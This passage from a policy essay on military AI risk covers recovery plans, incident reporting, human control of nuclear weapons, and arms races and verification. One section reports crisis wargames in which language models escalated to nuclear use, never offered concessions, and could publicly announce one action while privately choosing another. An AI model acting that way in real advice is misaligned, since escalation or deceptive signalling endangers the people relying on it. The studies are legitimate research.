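The United States already had a response plan for nuclear weapons accidents, which the military calls "Broken Arrows". The Defense Department has reported 32 of them since 1950, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Broken Arrow Accidents* (2016).

On 17 January 1966, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a refuelling tanker above Palomares, a farming village in southern Spain. Seven of the 11 airmen died. The conventional explosives in two bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over the village and its fields, but there was no nuclear explosion. A third bomb landed almost intact, and the fourth fell into the sea.

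*Palomares Summary Report* (Place, Cobb and Defferding, 1975), the official account, describes a quick response. A plane carrying 33 members of a disaster team took off from a base near Madrid just over two hours after the collision. A coordination centre in New Mexico kept information on response teams around the world. An existing agreement with Spain settled who would guard a crashed American aircraft and who would remove it.

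The Americans improvised much of the rest. They used the bomber's broken tail as a command post. Few of them spoke Spanish, the language of the villagers who had seen where things fell. The nearest telephone was 40 minutes away, and callers usually waited an hour for a line. Existing maps did not show Palomares, so searchers could not plot their finds properly until aerial photographs arrived a week later. Until the team had water trailers and showers, people washed off plutonium with buckets, brushes and soap.

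The worst shortage was of working radiation detectors. Plutonium gives off alpha particles, which travel only three or four centimetres in air and cannot pass through a blade of grass, so operators had to hold the detector almost against the ground, where stones and stalks pierced its thin window. On 19 January one survey stopped after 15 minutes because the instrument failed and there was no replacement. The air force eventually collected detectors from 23 locations on three continents. Place and colleagues write that nobody will ever know how far wind and people working near the craters spread the contamination in the meantime.

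The US government also handled public communication badly. Its policy was to neither confirm nor deny the presence of nuclear weapons abroad. Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013) describes press officers reduced to discussing "the thing that is not a bomb". The government acknowledged the missing bomb only on 2 March, more than six weeks after the crash. The navy recovered it on 7 April.

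The accident did lead to improvements. The air force commissioned a detector for radiation more penetrating than alpha particles, and a prototype was ready when another B-52 crashed at Thule in Greenland in January 1968. The old detectors would have been useless there because drifting snow would have blocked the alpha particles they relied on. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Project Crested Ice* records that officials met for two days that March to criticise their own response and proposed a new structure for emergency teams. By 1981 the Defense and Energy departments were rehearsing such accidents together, according to the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Joint DOD/DOE Nuclear Weapons Accident Exercise (NUWAX-81) After Action Report* (1981).

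Poor records were harder to correct. According to the U.S. Air Force, about 1,600 US personnel supported the clean-up, and some later sought compensation for illness. But workers had carried some of the first urine-sample containers into contaminated areas, which made the results unreliable. Air Force Medicine reports that in 2014, 48 years after the crash, the air force began giving the veterans' department a range of possible doses based on worst-case estimates.

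At Palomares, the arrangements officials had made beforehand worked within hours, but officials needed days or weeks to put together the ones they lacked. An AI failure could be harder to detect. Everyone at Palomares knew there had been an accident, whereas the clerks in the supply example might need three days to notice the failure.

### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

Organisations can learn from near misses before a disaster, but only if people report them. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what a controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

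The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were wary of it because the FAA also punishes them for breaking its rules. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting the reports.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a form with their name on it, so that an analyst can call with questions. NASA then returns the part with the name and keeps no copy. The FAA may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if they reported within ten days, broke it inadvertently and had no violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and sends out alerts when they reveal a hazard.

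In 2001 Denmark's parliament gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported incidents promptly. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The same law made failing to report an offence, so protection from punishment may not explain the whole increase. But the increase very probably came mostly from more reporting, not more incidents. An armed force that starts a similar scheme should therefore expect its recorded incidents to rise sharply, and its leaders will need to resist treating this as a sign of failure.

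### Reporting AI incidents in the military

As of 2026, no armed force is publicly known to have an equivalent system for AI. The US military looks for causes beyond individual blame after serious accidents. The US Army's *Preparing for the Worst* describes safety boards that plan for a 21-day investigation and, when they find human error, also examine training, standards, support and leadership. But a board starts work only after a mishap, so it would not examine a bad recommendation that an analyst quietly rejects.

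In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents across the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee's draft *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* covers unintended harm, AI that operates outside its approved limits, and near misses. An official would decide whether each case needed a local or wider response. In the most serious cases, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before it continued to use the system. The official would also have access to relevant logs and model information, which matters when a private company holds them.

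The draft calls for "non-punitive reporting" and forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that this protection is narrow, because it bars punishment only "on the basis of that report alone". A commander could still punish an analyst for the mistake described in the report. The reports would also go to an official inside the Pentagon, and the draft does not promise to keep the reporter's name secret, so it lacks two features that persuaded pilots to trust NASA.

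The defence bill that the House passed in July included the programme, according to MeriTalk, but it was still only a proposal in early December. Even a law may not be enough. Kane and Chaudhry report that the previous year's act provided for a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an AI oversight body, and that the Pentagon had missed all three deadlines by August 2026.

A separate Senate bill would require companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report incidents such as the theft of a model within 72 hours, and worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that it was material (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These reports could reveal faults that soldiers never see, but a company won't know when an analyst nearly approves the wrong building as a target.

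Public databases are a poor substitute because they rely on news reports. The OECD's *US Army Tests AI Systems to Manage Battlefield Data Overload in Europe* (2026), an entry in one such database, includes a machine-written assessment that classifies the tests as a "hazard" because they had not yet hurt anyone. Readers can't learn from it what went wrong during the tests. Even insiders may lack basic facts. Kane and Chaudhry write that nobody inside or outside the Maven programme can say how many of its identifications in the Iran campaign were correct.

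### When switching the system off does more harm

The main obstacle to recovery is dependence on the system that failed. In the supply example, leaving the faulty system on produces 40 bad orders a day, while switching it off delays every order the clerks can't handle. If *D* is the number of delayed orders a day, switching it off is better only when one bad order does more harm than *D*/40 delayed ones.

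| Clerks still able to do the work | Orders delayed each day | Delayed orders that one bad order must outweigh |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 500 | 12.5 |
| 12 | 1,400 | 35 |
| 0 | 2,000 | 50 |

The duty officer can disconnect the system at the first suspicion of a fault if all 40 clerks are available, but with none, the officer might reasonably leave the same software running even after confirming the fault. A force with 12 clerks can handle the 500 urgent orders by hand and leave the rest to the system while engineers repair it.

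Keeping the clerks an AI system could replace is expensive, and doing without them is a large part of the system's appeal. Their skills fade without practice, and the old radios, paper forms and spare parts disappear. Danzig warned, in work published by CNAS, that regaining control after a military has come to depend on a technology is "exceedingly costly, perhaps impossible".

A recent political decision had an effect similar to that of a fault in an AI model. When Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The Iran war began within days, and Central Command used Anthropic's model, Claude, in its targeting. If engineers had found a dangerous flaw in Claude on the first morning of the war, commanders would have had to choose between using it anyway and slowing the campaign.

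The shipping company Maersk had to make such a switch without warning in June 2017, when malware that Russian military intelligence had released against Ukraine spread around the world. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that staff kept about 80% of normal volume moving by hand while engineers reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Maersk was also lucky that a power cut had taken an office in Ghana offline, which saved a vital set of network records.

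### Practising without the network

Exercises can show whether a manual fallback works. At the US Army's National Training Center in California, a resident force plays the enemy and jams visiting units' radios and satellite navigation, so soldiers have to use paper maps and carry messages by hand. In the late 1990s the US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, but it resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

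An exercise can easily be too short to reveal a problem. A brigade that carries three days of supplies will look fine after two days without its logistics software. The simulated failure can also be too obvious. A unit under jamming, for example, knows at once that something is wrong. To rehearse the failure in the supply example, organisers would have to plant bad orders without warning and time how long the staff took to notice, disconnect the system and get urgent goods moving. The crew of the USS John S. McCain, who did not understand how to transfer steering between stations, needed this kind of practice before their ship collided with a tanker.

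### Could a good recovery plan encourage recklessness?

A commander who expects to recover quickly from a failure may field a system sooner or test it less. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that compulsory safety equipment in cars had a similar effect, with drivers taking enough extra risks to cancel out the lives it saved. Later research on seat-belt laws has generally found any such effect too small to cancel the benefit.

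For military AI, whether a plan for handling failures reduces total harm depends on how much of the harm is recoverable. If a plan reduces the damage from each failure by 60%, the force is worse off only if failures become more than 2.5 times as common. A good plan for a supply system might achieve a reduction that large. But if a plan reduces the damage by only 10%, an 11% rise in failures would almost cancel the benefit. Autonomous weapons are closer to the second case, because most of the harm happens at impact. After the Minab strike, a better plan could have brought a quicker admission and perhaps stopped other attacks based on old records, but it could not have saved the children in the school.

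The objection also assumes that leaders are more cautious when they lack a plan. Hegseth's order to field new models within 30 days suggests otherwise, since the Pentagon had no working system for reporting AI incidents when he gave it. Officials can reduce the remaining danger by approving a system only if it passes the usual tests and its users can recover from its failure. A logistics system, for example, might enter service only after its users had kept a brigade supplied for a week without it, and lose its approval if they could no longer do so a year later.

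## Is human control more reliable for nuclear weapons?

No recovery plan can undo a nuclear launch, so requiring a person to order one matters a great deal. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that the US defence law for 2025 also calls for this, and that the American and Chinese presidents endorsed the principle in November 2024. But the president would have to rely on sensors, software and advisers whose work nobody could fully check in the time available.

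### From the satellite to the launch order

In the American system, a warning of attack passes through several stages before a crew launches anything. In every row of the table below, a person makes the final decision, but AI could affect almost every stage.

| Stage | What happens | What AI could do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars later track the missiles | Combine these data with intelligence on enemy forces | An unfamiliar event or false data may look like an attack |
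| Warning assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real | Estimate how likely an attack is | Officers may accept the estimate without looking at the raw data |
| Advice | Commanders and advisers brief the president | Summarise events and compare options | The summary may leave out a doubt or a peaceful option |
| Decision | The president chooses | Nothing, if the choice stays with a person | The president may choose sensibly from a bad list |
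| Transmission | Coded orders go to the crews | Find working radio routes, or reassign missiles when some fail | Software may change which targets the missiles hit |

Austin Long, a former official on the US Joint Staff, assesses the risk of using AI for each function separately in a paper published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Computers already do much of the work of early warning, so he thinks AI would add only modestly to the existing risk of a false alarm. He is more cautious about using AI to advise the president, whose main aid is a binder of reference material known as the Black Book. Officials could put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases, then have the software predict what the president wants to know, and finally have it recommend a course of action. There is no obvious point in this sequence at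 which the reference book becomes an adviser. Long thinks each step is potentially reasonable and probably a little riskier than the one before.

AI can also shape the decision from outside the formal nuclear system. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and that many conventional sensors and networks feed into them. Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, saw no evidence in 2025 that any state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, but participants at the Federation's meeting in February 2026 said that parts of the American system already contained it. They may have been counting different things. For example, analysts already use machine learning to process the satellite images behind much American targeting, and they do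 so long before a crisis.

*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. This is only partly reassuring, because intelligence analysis is one way AI could influence a president without being connected to a nuclear weapon.

A government may also want to remove the person from the launch decision. The Soviet Union built a semi-automated system called Perimeter, which could enable a retaliatory launch under certain conditions without further action by the leadership. Long explains that Soviet leaders had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers with the authority to launch. He thinks a leader with the same worries today might be tempted by an AI that imitates their own judgment.

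### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported, with its highest reliability rating, that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It soon reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty in the bunker south of Moscow. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and relations with Washington were very bad.

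Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He thought five missiles were far too few for a real attack, and later told the Washington Post that nobody would start a war that way. He was an engineer who knew the satellite system well and considered it new and unreliable. Colleagues watching the satellite's pictures could not see a launch, but a rocket's flame was hard to make out because the missile fields lay near the line between day and night. Soviet radars showed nothing either, but that was weak evidence at first because missiles would take several minutes to rise above the radars' horizon.

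Petrov reported a malfunction while he was still unsure, and later put the odds that the alarm was false at roughly even. About 20 minutes passed before he could be confident that no missiles were coming. Investigators concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm.

The episode shows that a person who understands a system's weaknesses can reject a false alarm even when the computer reports high confidence in it, but not that most people would. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and he thought it lucky that he had been on shift. The episode also doesn't show that nuclear war would have followed if he had believed the computer. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet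 commanders would have wanted confirmation from radar before launching anything.

Petrov's best reason for doubt, that the warning showed too few missiles, also depended on the form the error took. It would not have applied on 9 November 1979, when an American warning centre reported a large-scale Soviet attack. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning. A second call confirmed the attack before a third declared it a false alarm. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, recounts that officials blamed a training tape, but that documents released in 2012 described a software fault that engineers apparently could not reproduce.

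An officer's doubt is also worth less in a crisis. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given night and *f* the chance of a false alarm. If the system never misses an attack, the chance that an alarm is real is roughly

*p* ÷ (*p* + *f*)

Suppose there is a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any given night is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, and the officer should strongly doubt any alarm. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in 100, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. The officer would be right to take it far more seriously, and would therefore be much less likely to catch a false alarm.

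### Why experts want more than a person at the end

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, began a study after its scientific advisers worried that a human in the loop might be "necessary but insufficient". For the study, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists and concluded that human control was "just the first necessary step". The interviews are more useful for the reasons the specialists gave than as an independent test of the idea, because the study set out to find risks that a human in the loop would not address.

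Several interviewees feared "good decisions based on bad information". An enemy could fake an adviser's voice, corrupt sensor data, or persuade a president that American forces would not obey an order to retaliate. A language model could also mislead a president even without enemy interference. It can produce a polished briefing in seconds, and the president may take the polish as a sign that experienced staff have weighed the evidence.

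Shaw and colleagues also worry that an enemy could use data from phones and apps to identify the crews who operate the weapons and send each member a message designed to frighten or distract them. One specialist imagined such attacks, planned over years, disabling 10% or more of a country's ability to retaliate. That figure is speculative, but phones have exposed soldiers before. Russia blamed its troops' phone use for a Ukrainian missile strike that killed 89 of them on New Year's Day 2023.

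Shanahan is more concerned with errors that accumulate. In a hypothetical case, image software reports a covered lorry as a missile launcher. A language model then summarises that report as evidence of preparations for war, and an analyst cites the report and the summary as separate sources. Each person in the chain has approved something, but the president hears of two warnings that both come from the same lorry. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know that AI has influenced what they are told.

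The 60 or so people at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting worried most consistently about speed. One panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis because it gives leaders and diplomats time to talk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, helped organise and pay for the meeting, but participants also saw benefits in some nuclear uses of AI.

These experts propose several measures beyond human approval of a launch:

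- Analysts should disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Shanahan also wants officials to trace AI's influence through conventional systems, and to have specialists attack those systems in exercises.
- Testers should examine each tool together with the people who use it, including how they respond to false alarms and manipulated data. The Federation adds that a tool approved for maintenance or logistics should need new tests and a new approval before anyone uses it for something more sensitive.
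- Congress should create a commission on nuclear security and new technology. Shaw and colleagues want it to cover attacks on people and networks as well as on weapons.

Disclosure is probably the easiest of these proposals to adopt, but a president will learn little from an "AI-assisted" label once it appears on every document. Labels would be more useful if they showed which claims rest on a model's output and which a person has checked against the original image or intercept. All of these proposals are based on expert judgment and accidents with older technology, since no modern AI system is publicly known to have caused a nuclear alert.

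### What happens when language models play crisis games

To learn how AI might advise leaders, researchers have had language models play the leaders. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models separately. Each model controlled all eight invented countries for 14 turns, with actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old.

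Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate test with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. The players led two rival nuclear powers and went through the same steps each turn:

1. The model assessed the situation and its opponent.
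2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do, and privately chose an action that could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions. Payne had scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. Payne also simulated accidents by having the program occasionally replace a chosen action with a more severe one. The opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

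At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table shows the share of its games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

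No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents reduced their level of violence after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight that had a time limit. With a time limit, its typical peak on Payne's scale rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic attack). However, these were only 12 games, and if deadlines had no effect on who won, a split at least that lopsided would still occur about 6% of the time. Payne also concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios, which differed between the two kinds of game.

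*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) says the study led to "alarming headlines", and critics soon found problems with it. A forum post titled *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that the accident rule took effect 46 times, or about one choice in 14, and that Payne's totals include the results. The rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, and only Gemini chose all-out war itself. The criticism is fair, but GPT-5.2 still doesn't look peaceful, because the actions it had chosen were a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign.

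A larger problem is that no people played Payne's game. He cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis, but that was a different exercise. His game had winners and losers, and one of its scenarios included the words "this opportunity may not come again". Human players might have used nuclear weapons freely too in a game where nobody dies. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, which describes a follow-up with more realistic scenarios, finds that the abstract games offer "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics".

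These games therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a real war is, and they don't measure whether a leader would follow a model's advice. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that nobody is "giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", and that he is concerned about models that shape human strategists' discussions.

For that purpose, the most important result may be that the models did not use the concessions open to them. In 1962 President Kennedy helped to end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. A president who relied on a model that never proposed a concession might not consider such a deal, even with the power to approve or reject the final choice. Because deadlines also affected the models' choices, staff could test a model by giving it the same crisis with and without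 the words "you have ten minutes", and distrust its advice if the recommendation changed for no good reason.

The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that the Pentagon should use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. Payne also thinks simulations could be valuable if researchers first establish where the models reason like people and where they don't. This use is sensible in peacetime, when planners can spend weeks checking an unexpected move that a model suggests, but they would not have time to do that in a crisis.

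### Rare decisions and short deadlines

Human control of nuclear weapons has some clear advantages over human review of targets in Gaza or Iran. No one has to approve a thousand nuclear strikes in a day, the national leader takes part personally, and everyone involved knows what a mistake would mean. But they have no earlier nuclear decisions to learn from, whereas an analyst who reviews ordinary targets can learn from past errors. Shaw and colleagues note that a president may face a nuclear decision without ever having rehearsed one.

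Shanahan observes that leaders might have days or weeks to consider using nuclear weapons in a worsening war, but only minutes if they want to launch before incoming missiles arrive. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Suppose officers need five minutes to detect and assess the attack, five more to brief the president, and eight to send the order and launch. That leaves the president 12 minutes to decide. If a submarine fires from close enough for its missile to arrive in 15 minutes, the president has no time to decide, because the other steps take 18 minutes.

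Leaders can avoid that deadline if they are willing to absorb an attack before responding. Davis, a former Pentagon official, argues that the United States could reasonably delay its response to a surprise attack for many hours. He would allow a launch under attack only as an option during an extreme alert, never as the default. He also wants the president to need an independent official's agreement before using nuclear weapons first, unless Congress has already approved the war.

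If a country waits for incoming missiles to land before retaliating, an attack might destroy its own missiles in their silos, kill the president or cut communications. Submarines at sea make the loss of the silo missiles easier to accept, and planners can prepare for the other two losses with successors and backup radio links. Waiting has a large advantage over every other check on a false alarm because nobody has to judge correctly under pressure, since no missiles will arrive if the alarm is false.

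Human control is probably more reliable for nuclear weapons than for ordinary targeting when leaders can wait, but it may be no better when they believe they must launch within minutes.

This is also the best argument for some uses of AI. Depp and Scharre (2024) argue that AI could improve early warning and help a country's forces survive an attack and retaliate, provided people do not simply defer to it. In the example above, software that cut the assessment from five minutes to three would give the president 14 minutes instead of 12. Better software could also reduce false alarms, though people would have even less practice at recognising those that remained.

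Engineers would struggle to show that such software works. Nobody has data from a large nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train it partly on simulated attacks. Shaw and colleagues suggest combining several different models by vote. As with duplicated sensors, voting gives little protection against a flaw that all the models share, and models trained on the same simulations could easily share one.

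AI could also reduce the time a president has to decide. Shanahan warns that a state might use it to track another's submarines and mobile missile launchers, the forces most likely to survive an attack. A president who no longer trusted the submarines to survive would have a much stronger reason to launch on warning. Assessing the warning two minutes faster would do little to make up for losing the option to wait.

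## Why might relations between rivals be the hardest part?

A president can delay launching nuclear weapons but has no say over whether another state uses AI to hunt American submarines. Much of the danger that Danzig described in 2018 likewise depends on foreign governments. In his summary for CNAS, he concludes that America's greatest challenges lie in "constructing our relationships with each other", rather than in our relationships to technologies.

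### How one state's accident becomes another's problem

Accidents can cross borders. The malware that crippled Maersk in 2017 was aimed at Ukraine, and a faulty AI hacking tool could spread the same way. A government can test its own tools before using them but has no authority over a rival's tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a state that acts cautiously on its own may weaken its AI industry and still face the same hazards from other states' AI.

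Danzig worried about the safety standards of America's rivals, but Chinese officials could now have the same worry about the United States, given Hegseth's preference for speed.

A rival may also mistake an accident for an attack. According to *Machine Failing*, if American and Chinese forces ever fight each other, an accident at sea is among the likeliest causes. Iran's government insisted that the USS Vincennes had shot down Flight 655 on purpose, although the American investigation found a series of errors.

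AI could make such an accident harder to explain. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a warning by the policy researcher Chris Meserole that a crisis of this kind would be exceedingly difficult to de-escalate. It adds that a government may be unable to explain convincingly why its system failed, or to guarantee that it won't fail again. Human approval on the other side may not help. In a hypothetical scenario from Breaking Defense, security software blames Russia for a North Korean attack on the US power grid, so the person deciding whether to retaliate is considering the wrong country.

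### Why both sides might choose speed

Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to field a new AI weapon fast or carefully. A state that fields fast against a careful rival gains 3, and the rival loses 3. If both field fast, neither gets ahead. Each state that fields fast also adds a 10% chance of an accident in which both states lose 20, an expected loss of 2 for each. The numbers are invented.

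| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | State 0, rival 0 | State −5, rival 1 |
| State is fast | State 1, rival −5 | State −4, rival −4 |

Both states would rather be careful together than fast together. But each does better by fielding fast, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, the state gets 1 instead of 0, and if the rival is fast, the state gets −4 instead of −5. So both field fast and end up with −4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

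Better engineering helps, but a state can make only its own systems safer. If one fast fielder halves its own accident chance to 5%, both states get −3 instead of −4, and two thirds of the remaining risk comes from the rival. The rival also receives half of the benefit without contributing. If making the improvement lowered a state's payoff by 1.5, neither state would do it alone, because it would gain only 1 from the reduced risk. If both did it, each would end up with −3.5 instead of −4. The two states could therefore gain from an agreement on safety features even if neither was willing to slow down.

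A state's choice also depends on how much damage it believes an accident would do. Fielding fast gains a state 3 and loses it a tenth of the damage from an accident, so being careful becomes the better reply once that damage exceeds 30. If only one state believes the damage would be that high, it will be careful while its rival keeps fielding fast, which gives it a selfish reason to show the rival how bad an accident would be. Danzig told Breaking Defense that he wanted potential opponents to plan together so that both understood "the risks of a mistake". But evidence that accidents are less damaging than people feared would encourage both sides to hurry.

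The game omits a lot. Real states choose many times, can pick any speed in between, and often can't see what the other has chosen. They differ in strength, and people in third countries may be hurt without having a say. The loss of 20 does not include a war that starts because one side mistakes the accident for an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which concerns artificial general intelligence, also argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, whereas in the game neither state's choice can influence the other's.

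### What race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance that its AI avoids disaster equals its safety level. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing to another, from 0 if it doesn't care to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

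If none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is

1 − µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or zero if µ is at least *e* × *n*. With µ at 1 and full enmity, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five teams face 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, the chance falls to zero, because winning is no longer worth the extra risk. Better relations make people safer in this model even though nobody has improved the technology.

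In both Armstrong and colleagues' model and the fielding game, competitors accept danger because speed helps them get ahead. But in the model only the winner's carelessness adds to the risk, whereas two armed forces can both keep dangerous systems in service after one has taken the lead.

In the same model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two fully hostile teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. A team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Governments should therefore distinguish between sharing what they know about accidents, which may encourage caution, and revealing how advanced their weapons are. But secrecy also makes trust and agreements harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a later model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities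 make it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace.

In some newer models, a disaster can be much worse than losing the race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They find that a pause can serve each state's own interest if losing control would do enough harm. At some intermediate levels of harm, both states prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.

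A small change to the fielding game produces the same result. In this version, a careful state loses 5, instead of 3, when its rival gets ahead. If an accident would mean a loss of between 30 and 50, each state does best by copying the other. They may both settle on careful or both on fast, and trust could decide which.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about a race to artificial general intelligence. In its model, both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the danger doesn't affect the choice between moving first and being beaten, and both sides race however great the danger is. The disagreement depends on whether one state's restraint lowers the total risk. For most weapons it would, since a drone that nobody fields can't malfunction. It might not if the rival is about to release the same dangerous system anyway.

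*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence on how people respond to these pressures. In the experiment, human players who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The players also took account of what their opponent had done before. Governments have more at stake and more advisers than the players did, but the result is a reason not to assume that a losing state will become more careful.

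### Why it is hard to check a promise about software

Each state will want proof that the other is being careful. Küsters and Conradie describe a promise that nobody can verify as "cheap talk". A state that keeps such a promise bears the burden, while its rival has no reason to behave differently.

Checks can deter cheating without being perfect. Suppose both states in the original game promise to be careful, and either will switch to fast if it catches the other cheating in time. A state that cheats gets 1 if it escapes detection and −4 if it is caught, so it does worse on average by cheating once its rival catches more than one cheat in five. If getting ahead were worth 10 instead of 3, the rival would have to catch more than two in three. False alarms could also set off the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

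Software is hard to inspect because it can change without any visible sign. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz recount. No such instrument can distinguish a drone that waits for human approval from one that doesn't. Küsters and Conradie point out that two AI systems with identical chips and code can behave very differently because of how engineers trained them. Even if inspectors approved a drone, its owner could load new software the next day.

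According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side has explained how this will work. Even a detailed promise would be hard to check, because an inspector would need to know both whether there was an approval button and whether the person using it had time to think.

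Inspection also exposes secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) identify this as the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. An inspector who reads a drone's targeting code to look for a human approval step might also learn which disguises fool the drone.

Forbidden work is easier to conceal when it shares a building with permitted work. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) borrows a comparison from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) between missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, and fermenters, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A big AI data centre falls somewhere in between. Its power supply and cooling are hard to hide, but the same chips may do commercial and military work on the same day.

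Daley thinks these problems reinforce each other. A state that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state can use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the first state's fear of spying. Better AI could add to the problem by extracting secrets from apparently harmless data. For example, records of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

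Technology alone can't determine how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept, rather than the result of a scientific calculation. The treaty the two states signed later that year left out underground tests.

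### Ways to inspect without seeing everything

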